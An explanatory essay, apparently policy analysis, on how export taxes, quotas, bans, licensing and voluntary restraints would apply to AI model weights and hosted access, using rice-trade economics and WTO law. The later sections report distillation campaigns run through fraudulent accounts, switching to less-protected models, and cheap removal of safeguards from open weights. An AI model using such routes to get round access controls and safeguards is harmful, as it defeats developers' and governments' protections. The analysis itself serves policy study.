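# Choosing an export restriction for AI model weights: taxes, quotas, bans or licences under different demand elasticities

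## The five export instruments and the two ways to export a model

An export restriction is a government measure that makes it harder or more expensive to sell something abroad. Governments have long applied such measures to grain, timber and metals. They can apply the same measures to frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day, by controlling who abroad may hold a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) or use the model at all. A government can tax the export, cap it, ban it, license it, or press developers to hold back. Each instrument stops some sales that both buyer and seller wanted, and the size of that loss depends on the instrument, how buyers respond to price and what the country is exporting. Economists worked out these losses for goods such as rice and steel, and model weights are an unusual good to apply that analysis to.

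### The five instruments

An export duty, usually called an export tax, is a charge on a product as it leaves the country. It can be a percentage of the product's value or a fixed sum per unit. In 2007 Argentina charged 27.5% on soybeans, 24.5% on soybean oil and 5% on biodiesel, according to the OECD's *The Economic Impact of Export Restrictions on Raw Materials* (2010). Because the duty was highest on unprocessed beans, Argentine processors could buy them cheaply. Firms may export as much as they like under a duty, as long as the duty is paid.

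A quantitative restriction instead limits the volume of exports, usually through a quota, which caps how much may leave the country. Angola, for example, put a temporary quota on scrap metal in 2024, according to the OECD's (2026) inventory of export restrictions on critical raw materials.

A prohibition bans exports, though governments sometimes grant exceptions. Cameroon banned log exports in 2004 so that companies would process the wood at home. For the five years before that, exporters had needed a certificate of registration under a scheme that aimed to keep 70% of production for local processing.

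A licensing requirement means that exporters must get approval first. Nigeria introduced one in 2024 for niobium, tantalum and vanadium products. Licensing is the most adjustable of the five instruments because, under the OECD (2026) definitions, a scheme can restrict exports by product, destination or purpose of sale.

The remaining instrument is the voluntary export restraint. *Export Controls* (Bonarriva, Koscielski and Wilson, 2009) defines it as an arrangement in which a country agrees to limit its exports of a good to one trading partner, often because that partner threatens sanctions. *Safeguard measures*, a World Trade Organization guide, gives cars, steel and semiconductors as examples. For AI models, the term needs a slightly broader meaning that covers any limit developers or their government accept by agreement or under pressure, without a binding rule. The pressure may well come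 from the developers' own government.

This list of five differs slightly from the one in Kim (2010), *Recent Trends in Export Restrictions*, to which it is often attributed. In the version of the paper that opens the OECD's 2010 volume, Kim lists prohibitions, quotas, licensing, duties and minimum export prices, drawing on the WTO's Trade Policy Reviews, the periodic assessments of each member's trade policy. Marceau (2016), in *WTO and Export Restrictions*, gives the same list. Neither includes voluntary restraints, which appear in a table that Bonarriva and colleagues compiled from earlier OECD work. They are included here because a government could realistically ask developers to limit exports voluntarily. A minimum export price acts much like a duty, except that the seller keeps the extra money.

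The categories also overlap. Bonarriva and colleagues point out that a high enough tax has the same effect as a ban, and the OECD (2026) says the same of the strictest licensing. Governments also often hand out quotas as licences. The instruments differ in what the government fixes. With a tax, it fixes the gap between the home price and the foreign price, and buyers decide the quantity. With a quota, it fixes the quantity and the price adjusts. With discretionary licensing, it may fix neither in advance, and an official decides case by case.

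### Two ways to export a model

A developer can export a model through weights transfer, which means sending a copy of the weights. A recipient with enough computing power can then run or alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge. An open-weight model is the extreme case, because anyone may download it.

The other way to export a model is hosted access. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and the foreign customer sends requests and receives answers through an app or an API (a connection that lets one program call another). The provider can see the account, charge for each use and later cut the customer off, none of which is possible once a customer has the weights file. Customers can still copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

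The two routes differ in marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. This is close to zero for another copy of a file but not for another month of hosted access, where every request uses computing power. Copies of the file are also non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else.

Suppose a foreign firm would pay up to $100 for a month of hosted access that costs the provider $60 to supply, and the provider sells at cost. The sale creates $40 of value. A $30 tax raises the price to $90, and the firm still buys, so $30 moves from the firm to the treasury and no value is lost. A $50 tax raises the price to $110, so the firm doesn't buy and the $40 is lost, which economists call a deadweight loss. If the firm would also pay up to $100 for a copy of the weights, which costs almost nothing to make, a tax or ban that stops that sale destroys nearly the whole $100 of value.

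A quota generates income called quota rent. If the government allows 1,000 foreign subscriptions, and exactly 1,000 customers want one at $90, the holders of the right to sell can charge $90 for something that costs them $60. The rent is $30 per sale. Developers collect it if the government gives the rights away, but the government collects it if it auctions them. Bonarriva and colleagues refer to this rent when they note that licensing can enrich the government or other parties, since export opportunities have become scarce.

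The price elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. If a 10% price rise cuts purchases by 20%, the elasticity is 2 and demand is elastic. If it cuts them by 3%, the elasticity is 0.3 and demand is inelastic. The loss from every instrument depends on the elasticity, but how it depends differs between instruments.

### Why trade law favours duties

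Article XI of the *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (GATT), the WTO's treaty on trade in goods, forbids members to maintain "prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges" on imports or exports, including restrictions imposed through quotas or licences. A government that wants to reduce rice exports may therefore tax them, but it may not cap them unless an exception applies.

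Japan's trade ministry, METI, gives the standard reason, which is that quantity limits distort trade. A trader who faces a duty can still pay it and sell. A trader who faces a full quota cannot sell at any price. The preference makes good sense for imports, where members have also agreed ceilings on their tariffs. For exports there is mostly no ceiling. Marceau explains that members may levy export duties at any level unless they have promised otherwise, and that the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed this reading in a dispute over Chinese raw materials. China is one of the members that did promise: when it joined, it agreed to confine export duties to 84 listed items. Development Asia's *Protecting and Enhancing Multilateral Rules on Export Restrictions* calls the gap a loophole, and it is hard to disagree, given that a large enough duty stops trade as surely as a ban does. (The loophole is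 of little use to Washington, because the US Constitution forbids export taxes.)

Whether GATT allows export licensing depends on how the licences are granted. In a case about Argentine import rules, the Appellate Body held that a condition on trade breaches Article XI only if it limits trade, and that a complainant can show this from the measure's design without producing figures. So a licence that every applicant receives is probably safe, but one that officials may refuse probably needs an exception. Article VIII also requires fees other than duties to stay near the cost of the service, so a government can charge for processing a licence application but must levy a duty to raise significant revenue from exports.

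Governments widely used voluntary restraints in the 1980s to get around these rules. The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, a result of the trade negotiations that ended in 1994, prohibits them, but they may not have disappeared. *The Return of Voluntary Export Restraints?*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, describes recent negotiations in which WTO members again agreed to limit trade between them.

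The most troublesome rule for AI models may be GATT's Article XIII, which bars a member from restricting exports of a product to one country unless it similarly restricts exports of that product to all others. Soybean taxes usually meet that standard easily, but a control on models is likely to fail it because the government typically wants to keep the model from particular rivals while sales to allies continue.

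Such a government needs one of the exceptions. Article XI allows temporary export limits to relieve critical shortages of food or other essential products, which doesn't help here. Article XX permits measures for certain public purposes, including measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" and measures to conserve natural resources that could run out. A control meant to keep a model away from people who would build biological weapons might qualify on health grounds. The government would have to show that the control was necessary and that it satisfied the article's opening paragraph, which rules out arbitrary discrimination between countries. Article XXI, the security exception, fits better. It lets a member take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in circumstances that include arms traffic, supplies for a foreign military,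 and war or another emergency in international relations.

### Is a file a good?

All of this assumes that the export is a good. Services fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in which each member lists how much access it gives foreign suppliers. Those lists cover imports and contain no rule on export restrictions as direct as Article XI.

WTO members have not settled whether a download falls under the treaty on goods or the treaty on services. Software used to cross borders on disks, which are plainly goods, but now it arrives without them. In 1998 members asked both their council on goods and their council on services to study the problem, and Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, reports that the classification "remains open" 28 years later. Over that period members kept renewing a promise not to charge customs duties on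 "electronic transmissions", but they could not agree on what the phrase meant. India, South Africa and Indonesia took it to cover only the signal, while a mixed group of richer and poorer economies took it to cover the content as well. The EU has long maintained that transmissions can be services, in which case the question of customs duties does not arise. The promise lapsed in March 2026 when ministers failed to agree on an extension, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes a later meeting that did not revive it.

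Transferring weights is much like shipping software on a disk, while hosted access is more like a service that the provider performs in its own data centre. If that analogy holds, Article XI covers a ban on transferring weights but not a ban on hosted access, even when both bans keep the same customer from the same model. Both could count as services under the EU's reasoning.

### What governments use, and for what

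The OECD's inventory is the best count of the export restrictions governments use. It covers 65 raw materials and 80 producing countries, and the number of products under at least one restriction rose fivefold between 2009 and 2024. Export taxes and licensing requirements are the most common instruments, which the OECD links to their easier treatment under WTO rules. But those rules only partly explain what governments choose. Of the new measures in 2024, 38% were licensing requirements, about a quarter were outright prohibitions and 12% were quotas. Prohibitions had risen sharply since 2019.

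Rich countries seldom tax exports. Kim found that 65 of 128 WTO members had export duties between 2003 and 2009, including 21 of the 25 least developed countries but only 4 of the 31 in the OECD.

The inventory excludes controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, as well as sanctions and other measures that apply only to some trading partners. Most controls on AI models would fall into those categories. The percentages therefore describe how governments restrict exports of materials such as manganese and scrap, and are weak evidence about what works for a sensitive technology.

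The motives differ too. Governments cited revenue for over 47% of the 2024 raw-material measures for which they gave a reason. Other common aims are cheap inputs for local factories and stable food prices at home. Bonarriva and colleagues contrast this worldwide pattern with American policy, which mostly restricts advanced technologies that could compromise national security. Controls on AI models fit the American pattern because their purpose is to prevent harm, such as a cyberattack or a weapons programme that a foreign user could not have managed without the model.

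Kim observes that governments prefer duties when they want to help local processors, who benefit from the price gap, and quantity limits when they want to protect the environment, because environmental harm depends on volume. Harm from an AI model resembles the environmental case, at least if it depends on who has access and not on what they paid. Kim also warns that an export limit on a polluting product may push more of it onto the home market, so the pollution continues. Similarly, an export control does not prevent misuse by domestic customers.

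The purpose of a restriction also changes how to judge its deadweight loss. When a government taxes soybean exports to help its biodiesel plants, the lost trade counts against a commercial gain, and economists can measure both in money. When it restricts exports of a model, the lost trade counts against some protection from harm. A ban that destroys $1 billion of trade may be worthwhile if it prevents a $10 billion disaster, but may be wasteful if the foreign buyer gets an equally good model elsewhere. Buyers of ordinary goods have switched suppliers in this way. In 2007, India put an export duty on chromite, an ore used in making steel. Marceau recounts that China, until then the biggest buyer, turned to other suppliers, above all South Africa.

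## How the loss from each instrument depends on demand elasticity

When a government restricts exports of a physical good, the units that would have gone abroad sell at home for a lower price, because they are worth less to home buyers than to foreigners. This difference in value is the deadweight loss. If home buyers respond strongly to the lower price, the loss is smaller under some restrictions and larger under others.

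Mitra and Josling (2009) found in *Agricultural Export Restrictions* that export taxes do the most damage to goods with elastic demand, such as fruit and timber, while quotas and bans do the most damage to staples with inelastic demand, such as rice. They wrote just after the food price surge of 2007 and 2008, when many governments restricted grain exports.

An export tax fixes the gap between the home and foreign prices, so the home price drops by the amount of the tax if the world price stays the same. The more elastic demand is, the more units move from the export market to the home market, and the larger the loss.

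Under a quota or a ban, the government sets how many units must stay at home, and the elasticity of demand determines how far the price must fall before home buyers will take them. The price falls further when demand is inelastic, so inelastic demand makes the loss from a quota or ban larger.

In both cases the loss is half the cut in exports multiplied by the fall in the home price. Units kept at home are worth less to home buyers than to foreigners, and the difference grows from almost nothing on the first unit to the full price gap on the last, so it averages half the gap.

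### A worked example

Suppose a country has harvested 150 tonnes of rice and can't grow more this year. The world price is $10 a tonne, and the country is too small to affect it. At that price, domestic buyers take 100 tonnes and the other 50 are exported. Let ε be the elasticity of domestic demand at this starting point, and assume the demand curve is a straight line. Each $1 fall in the domestic price then raises domestic purchases by 10ε tonnes.

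- A tax of $1 a tonne lowers the home price by $1 and keeps 10ε more tonnes at home. The loss is ½ × 1 × 10ε, or 5ε dollars.
- A quota that cuts exports by 10 tonnes lowers the home price by 1/ε dollars. The loss is ½ × 10 × 1/ε, or 5/ε dollars.
- A ban keeps all 50 tonnes at home and lowers the price by 5/ε dollars. The loss is ½ × 50 × 5/ε, or 125/ε dollars.

| Home elasticity (ε) | Loss from the $1 tax | Loss from the 10-tonne cut | Loss from the ban |
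|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $1.25 | $20 | formula fails |
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $10 | $250 |
| 1 | $5 | $5 | $125 |
| 2 | $10 | $2.50 | $62.50 |
| 4 | $20 | $1.25 | $31.25 |

The ban cuts exports five times as much as the quota and makes the price fall five times as far, so the loss is 25 times as large.

The tax and the quota cause the same loss when ε is 1. The tax causes a smaller loss when ε is below 1, and the quota does when ε is above 1. This crossing point depends on the sizes of the tax and quota chosen for the example. If the quota cut exports by 20 tonnes, the losses would be equal when ε is 2. The example therefore doesn't show that governments should tax goods with inelastic demand and put quotas on the rest.

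At an elasticity of 1, the tax and the quota both leave a home price of $9 and exports of 40 tonnes. Liefert, Westcott and Wainio (2013), in *Modifying Export Taxes and Quotas To Make Them Less Market-Distorting*, show that for any export tax there is a quota that produces the same prices, quantities and loss, and that raises the same revenue if the government sells the export licences for the full price gap. At an elasticity of 2, for instance, the $1 tax cuts exports by 20 tonnes and causes a loss of $10. A quota that cuts exports by the same amount causes the same loss.

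Elasticity does not make either instrument wasteful in itself, but it matters because governments usually have to set the tax rate or quota without knowing the elasticity. A tax may then stop much more trade, or a quota may push the home price much lower, than they intended.

The loss is also small compared with the amounts transferred. With the $1 tax and an elasticity of 1, growers lose $150, home buyers gain $105 and the treasury gains $40, so the net loss is $5. Under the matching quota, the $40 is quota rent instead of tax revenue.

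The ban formula overstates the loss when the elasticity of demand is below 0.5, because the home price it assumes, 10 − 5/ε dollars, is then negative. Sellers would store some of the rice or let it rot rather than pay people to take it. At an elasticity of 0.25, home buyers would take only 125 tonnes even if rice were free. If the other 25 tonnes went to waste, the true loss would be $375, but the formula gives $500. The loss can never exceed $500 in this example, because the exports would have earned only that much.

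The tax formula also has a limit, because at an elasticity of 5 the $1 tax stops all 50 tonnes of exports and so has the same effect as a ban.

### The short run and the long run

Mitra and Josling's summary table covers bans, taxes and quotas over two periods. In the short run, farmers have already planted, so the elasticity of supply doesn't affect the loss from any of the three. More elastic home demand reduces the loss from a ban or a quota but increases the loss from a tax.

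In the long run farmers can switch to other crops. More elastic demand still reduces the loss from a ban or a quota and increases the loss from a tax, and more elastic supply now does the same. When farmers grow less, a ban leaves less surplus for home buyers to absorb, so the home price doesn't fall as far. Under a tax the home price falls by the full tax however much farmers grow, and the drop in production adds to the loss.

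If supply in the example also has an elasticity of 1, each $1 fall in price cuts the harvest by 15 tonnes. With a home demand elasticity of 1, the loss from the tax then rises from $5 to $12.50, while the loss falls from $5 to $2 for the quota and from $125 to $50 for the ban.

To avoid some of the long-run loss, Liefert and colleagues propose letting producers export anything further untaxed once they have sold a set amount at home or exported it with the tax. In the example, this would save up to $7.50 of the $12.50. They admit that each producer would prefer to let the others meet the requirement.

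Home demand can also change over time in ways that neither elasticity captures. China put quotas and taxes on exports of molybdenum, a metal used in strong steels, partly to conserve it. *Economics of Export Restrictions as Applied to Industrial Raw Materials* (Fung and Korinek, 2013) reports that production rose from 41,900 tonnes in 2006 to 94,000 in 2011, although the restrictions should have reduced it. Exports of more heavily processed molybdenum products rose by 120% in 2007, though from a very low base. Cheap raw material at home had probably helped the processors expand.

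### Whose demand matters

All these formulas use the demand elasticity of buyers in the exporting country. Summaries often leave this out. IPC (2009), a policy brief from the food trade council that published Mitra and Josling's paper, says only that bans and quotas are "most detrimental for staple goods with inelastic demand". Fung and Korinek, who apply the rule to metals, don't specify whose demand they mean either. A reader could easily assume that the elasticity is that of foreign customers, since the restriction keeps them out.

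In the rice example, the foreign customers' elasticity does not affect the loss. The customers pay $10 both before and after the restriction, because other countries can replace the missing tonnes at the same price.

The distinction matters for AI models because debates about controlling them usually depend on how foreign customers would respond. Putting a foreign elasticity into 5ε or 5/ε would give a meaningless answer. The formulas also assume that anything not sold abroad goes to a home buyer, which is true of a tonne of rice but not of a copy of a file.

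When the exporter is big enough to raise the world price, the loss to foreigners depends on the elasticity of foreign demand. Mitra and Josling analyse this case for a ban. Foreign consumers pay more and foreign producers earn more, but the consumers lose more than the producers gain. This net loss is smaller when foreign demand is more elastic.

### The estimate for India's rice ban

India banned exports of non-basmati rice in November 2007 and of basmati in April 2008. The government later allowed exports of some premium rice, but the wider ban on grain exports lasted until 2011 (Elleby, Hansen and Yu, 2015, *Domestic Price and Welfare Effects of the 2007-11 Indian Grain Export Restrictions*).

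Mitra and Josling estimated the effect of a complete ban in 2008. They fitted straight-line demand curves for India and for the rest of the world to annual data from 1980 to 2006, and assumed that supply followed its past trend. They projected that the ban would raise the price outside India from $433.70 to $1,300.71 a tonne, in 2005 dollars. Consumers there would lose $304.9 billion and producers would gain $298.5 billion, for a net loss of $6.38 billion.

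That figure is the loss to the rest of the world and excludes India's own loss. CUTS International, where Mitra was research director, later published *Alternatives India can look at to mitigate effects of its export prohibitions*, which describes the figure more broadly as a decline in "global economic welfare".

A more obvious flaw in the estimate is the projected price of rice inside India, which is minus $542 a tonne. Mitra and Josling acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the straight-line demand curve and the assumption that Indians would buy the whole crop, when much of it would probably have gone into public stocks.

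The worked example broke down in the same way. With a straight demand line and a fixed harvest, a ban produces a negative price whenever the home elasticity is smaller than exports divided by home consumption. That ratio was 50/100, or 0.5, in the example. In the Indian projection it was 7.41 million tonnes over 94.45 million, or about 0.08. The fitted demand curve implies an elasticity of only about 0.03, so the projected price had to be negative.

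The $6.38 billion comes from the demand curve for the rest of the world, so the negative price doesn't directly affect it, but a mismatch in quantities does. The ban keeps 7.41 million tonnes in India, yet consumption elsewhere falls by 14.73 million. Mitra and Josling estimated the markets separately, so the two quantities didn't have to match. If the rest of the world had lost only the 7.41 million tonnes, the same demand curve would give a price of about $870 and a net loss of about $1.6 billion, a quarter of the published figure.

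Outside evidence suggests that the projected price was too high. Fung and Korinek cite Martin and Anderson's finding that the trade policies of all countries together explained 45% of the rise in the world rice price between 2006 and 2008. India alone probably could not have tripled the price.

India restricted rice exports again in 2022 and 2023. Its July 2023 ban covered non-basmati white rice, which made up about a quarter of its rice exports. *Bilateral Trade Welfare Impacts of India's Export Ban of Non-Basmati Rice* (Fathelrahman, Osman and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of trade between twelve regions and estimates that the ban caused a global net loss of $1.7 billion, or $1.1 billion if importing countries cut their own rice tariffs by 75%.

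India has used several instruments on rice exports at once, which allows a rough comparison. Food Security Portal's *After a year, India's rice export restrictions continue to fuel high prices* compares the ten months from August 2023 with the same months a year earlier. Exports of non-basmati white rice and broken rice, which were both banned, fell by 88% and 78%. Exports of parboiled rice, which faced a 20% duty, fell by 11%. Basmati faced only a minimum export price, and its exports rose by 18%. These are different products with different buyers, so the differences don't measure the effect of the instruments alone, but the parboiled figure shows that most trade can continue under a substantial tax.

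By mid-2025 India had removed nearly all of these restrictions apart from licensing, according to the OECD (2025). Free Press Journal's *India's Rice Exporters Dodge Immediate Restrictions* reports that new export duties remain possible because domestic rice prices have risen 17%.

### Exporters that can raise the world price

India supplies about 40% of world rice exports, and CGIAR's *World rice market update* reports that Thai export prices fell by 9% in the week after India relaxed its restrictions. An exporter this large can gain overall by restricting exports.

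Bouët and Laborde Debucquet (2010) explain in *Economics of Export Taxation in a Context of Food Crisis* that a small exporter always loses from an export tax. A large exporter gets a higher price for what it still sells abroad, and it gains overall if that extra income exceeds the deadweight loss.

Suppose the country in the worked example is large, foreign demand for its rice has an elasticity of 3, and home demand has an elasticity of 1. A $1 tax now raises the world price by 40 cents and lowers the home price by 60 cents, and exports fall from 50 to 44 tonnes. The country earns an extra $17.60 on the 44 tonnes and suffers a deadweight loss of $1.80, so it is $15.80 better off. Foreign buyers lose $18.80, and the world loses $3 overall. Here the foreign elasticity does matter to the exporting country, and it determines which tax rate would bring in the most.

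Liefert and colleagues show that a large exporter can gain from a tax or from a matching quota. Mitra and Josling conclude that every export restriction harms the country that imposes it, but that is true only of small exporters. Their analysis of the home market holds the world price constant, which is hard to reconcile with a rice estimate in which the world price triples. Liefert and colleagues call the treatment of market power in this earlier work incomplete for their purposes.

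India may have gained from its 2008 restrictions on rice exports. Fathelrahman and colleagues cite an estimate that the measures raised Indian national income by $260 million while reducing welfare worldwide. A complete ban could not have produced this gain, since a country that exports nothing earns nothing from a higher world price. But India still exported some rice in 2008, about 2 million tonnes according to a projection quoted by Mitra and Josling.

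Such gains may not last. Bouët and Laborde Debucquet point out that farmers elsewhere respond to the higher price by growing more, which partly reverses the rise. Buyers also find other suppliers. After the 2023 restrictions, Senegal's imports of Indian broken rice fell by almost 80%. Senegal had to pay more, but the Food Security Portal found that its total imports of broken rice fell by only 2%, because Brazil, Pakistan, Thailand and others filled the gap.

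### When a matched tax and quota stop being equivalent

Fung and Korinek also compare taxes and quotas when there are only a few sellers. In their main model, two mining firms, one in each country, compete by choosing how much to produce. A tax and a quota that allow the same quantity of exports lead to the same output and prices, as in a competitive market.

They then describe cases where a quota does more harm. One is when firms compete on price, normally undercutting each other until almost no profit is left. If a quota caps one firm's sales, its rival can raise prices without losing all its customers, and both may end up charging more, much as if they had agreed to. Another is when a single company controls all the exports. Under a quota, it can raise its foreign price and keep the whole quota rent, whereas under a tax that money would go to the government.

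For a fast-growing market, the most important difference between a tax and a quota is that exports can grow with foreign demand under a tax, but not once a quota is full.

In the earlier example of a small exporter with a home elasticity of 1, the $1 tax and the 40-tonne quota each cause a loss of $5. If foreign demand pushes the world price from $10 to $12, the country would export 70 tonnes with no restriction. Under the tax it exports 60, and the loss is still $5. Under the quota it still exports 40 and the home price stays at $9, so the gap between the home and world prices grows from $1 to $3, and the loss rises to $45.

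If demand falls, the quota causes a smaller loss than the tax. If the world price dropped to $9, the country would export only 40 tonnes even without a restriction, so the quota would cause no loss. The tax would still cut exports to 30 tonnes and cause a loss of $5.

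## Why copies of a model behave differently from exported goods

The rice formulas assume that a country sells at home whatever it doesn't export. But under a ban on exporting a model's weights, the developer doesn't make the copies it would have exported, and any home customer who wanted one at the going price already has it, so the home price doesn't change. The ban therefore causes a loss of foreign sales instead of the loss that Mitra and Josling described.

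Economists use the term information goods for products such as software and books, whose first copy is expensive and whose later copies cost almost nothing. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) applies this theory to language models and traces it to 1999 work by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. It describes a model as non-rival but excludable, since its owner can refuse access. Export controls depend on excludability, and a developer that transfers weights passes the power to refuse access to the recipient.

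### What a ban on copies costs

Suppose 50 foreign buyers each pay $10 for a copy that costs nothing to make. A ban costs the seller $500 in profit, whatever the elasticity of home demand. In the rice example, the loss would reach its maximum of $500 only if all the rice kept at home went to waste.

Foreign buyers lose too, because some of them would have paid more than $10. If foreign demand is a straight line with elasticity e at that price, each $1 rise in price drives away 5e of the 50 buyers, so the last one leaves when the price has risen by 10/e dollars. The average buyer would have gained half of that, or 5/e dollars, so the 50 buyers together lose 250/e dollars.

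| Elasticity | Rice ban: loss at home | Copy ban: seller's loss | Copy ban: foreign buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $250 | $500 | $500 |
| 1 | $125 | $500 | $250 |
| 2 | $62.50 | $500 | $125 |
| 4 | $31.25 | $500 | $62.50 |

The rice column uses home buyers' elasticity of demand, and the last column uses foreign buyers'. Foreigners lost nothing from the rice ban because they could buy identical rice elsewhere for $10. If they can't buy a frontier model, the best they can get is a similar one, and e partly reflects how similar it is. If a rival's model does nearly the same job, e is high and foreign buyers lose little from the ban, but the seller still loses $500.

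A government that cares only about its own country's loss can calculate the cost of a complete ban without knowing any elasticity, as long as it knows what foreign sales would have earned. It needs the elasticity of foreign demand to work out what the ban costs its allies. It also needs that elasticity to assess any restriction that lets some sales continue, because it determines how many buyers a higher price drives away.

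The row for an elasticity of 1 is the most likely to apply, because a seller that pays nothing per copy and charges everyone the same price earns the most at that elasticity. If the elasticity were lower, the seller could earn more by raising the price, since it would lose few buyers. If it were higher, the seller could earn more by cutting the price. At an elasticity of 1, the ban destroys $750 of value, two-thirds of it the seller's. Real developers may depart from this, for instance by charging less now to win customers from a rival.

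All of this assumes the model is already trained. Farmers who expect an export ban plant less rice, and developers who expect one may train fewer or smaller models. Suppose training costs $800, and 60 home customers also pay $10 each, with an elasticity of 1. If the government bans exports after training, the country loses $500. If the developer expects the ban, it won't train the model, because home sales of $600 don't cover the cost. The country then loses the developer's $300 profit and the $300 that home customers would have gained, or $600 in total. If training cost $500 instead, the developer would still train the model and the loss would stay at $500.

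A little evidence suggests that developers rely on a wide customer base to pay for training. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that a 1% higher training cost goes with a price only 0.43% higher, and infers that providers spread the cost over more users. With only 18 observations, the estimate is weak evidence of how much losing an export market would cut training budgets.

### One recipient can supply all the others

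A licensing office that approves 50 tonnes of rice for export knows that about 50 tonnes will leave, but if it approves 50 copies of a model, it knows much less about how many people will end up using it.

In the example with an elasticity of 1, a hundred foreigners would take a copy if it were free. If the first buyer passes the file to anyone who asks, all hundred can have the model, but the official record shows one export and the seller earns $10 instead of $500.

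Most buyers would have good reasons not to share the weights. They may have signed a contract, and a firm that has paid for an advantage doesn't usually give it to competitors. But the control works only if every recipient keeps the file private. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40% with 50 recipients and 63% with 100.

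Open-weight models show how widely copies can spread without restrictions. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These are lawful copies that Alibaba encouraged, so their number is an upper bound on how widely a restricted model might spread.

The same property also causes problems for importing governments. In a report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of this use is hard to track. A firm can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into products without disclosing where it came from.

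A copy is useless without the computing power to run it, so limits on chips can still restrict a model's use after its weights have spread.

### A transfer cannot be recalled

India banned rice exports in 2007, lifted the ban and imposed another in 2023. Each decision applied to later shipments, so wrongly banning or allowing exports affected only some months of trade. A ban on transferring model weights doesn't affect copies that have already been exported. The government can ban transfers of future models at any time, but once it allows the first transfer of a given model, it may be unable to reverse that decision.

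Physical technology is easier to withdraw than AI models, though still expensive. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that replacing AI models would be harder, because investigators would first have to trace every model derived from them.

The developer also loses control over how the model behaves. A company that provides hosted access can refuse dangerous requests and tighten its filters when it finds a gap. Someone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards. The committee estimates that doing so for the newest open-weight model from the Chinese lab Zhipu (also called Z.ai) costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

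How much a permanent transfer matters depends on how soon others catch up. The committee reports that an American developer tested Zhipu's model in September 2026 and found it could build complete cyber exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier because of the danger. On this one ability, then, keeping the weights in the country preserved the lead for only about five months, though that could greatly help people repairing vulnerable software.

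Anyone who steals the weights can avoid export taxes, quotas, bans and licensing rules alike. Because the thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, the developer may not notice. A ban can make theft more profitable by removing lawful sellers. In the example, the keenest foreign buyer would still pay nearly $20 for a copy. Each licensed recipient also adds another set of computers the file could be stolen from, so a government that licenses weights has to judge the recipient's security as well as its intentions.

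### Hosted access is closer to rice

Hosted access is far more like an ordinary good. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Du explains that every token uses chips, memory bandwidth and energy, and that hardware supply caps output. One customer's use leaves less for the others, and the provider can measure that use.

Zhang and Zhang describe models as serving millions of people at almost no marginal cost, which fits the weights file. Their theory also includes a congestion point, beyond which users start to get in each other's way, and this applies to the service that runs the model.

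Suppose the 50 foreign customers buy subscriptions for $10 that cost the provider $6 to supply. A ban now costs the provider $200 instead of $500, because the provider saves $300 on computing. At that supply cost, $10 is the most profitable price if the elasticity of foreign demand is 2.5, so foreign buyers lose $100. The total loss is $300, compared with $750 for copies of the file.

If computing power is scarce, the rice formula applies again. Suppose the provider has already paid for enough chips to serve 150 customers, 100 at home and 50 abroad. After a ban, it has room for 50 more customers at home, but it must cut its price to attract them. If it fills all 50 places, the home loss is 125/ε dollars, where ε is the elasticity of home demand. Foreign customers still lose 250/e dollars. The provider may prefer to use the spare chips to train its next model, and then the home price falls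 less.

A government that allows hosted access can end it later, because the provider can cut customers off, but customers keep whatever they learned or built in the meantime.

### How hosted access leaks

Customers can save, copy and sell a model's answers, and they can also resell access to the model. Du says that customers cannot resell tokens because each one is used up as the model produces it, but this is true only of the computation. Hosted access is a rival service that produces a non-rival product, and a competitor that collects enough answers can use them for distillation.

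Developers often distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, but they object when competitors do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs were getting round what amounted to a ban.

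By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gives totals for five of them.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
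| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February figure. Part of the increase may come from better detection. The totals also overstate how much training data the labs obtained. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, and Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training.

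Tighter access seems to have helped. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. Zhipu tried to extract cyber abilities from Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, which Zhipu's staff thought had weaker protection. If a control applies to only one developer, distillers may therefore switch to another.

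A developer can also make hosted access harder to exploit after a leak, but it cannot slow a lab that already has the weights. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but missed the date, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the delay partly to better defences against distillation. That explanation comes from one anonymous source, and new American limits on overseas computing power may delay the model further.

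### How much the distillers gain

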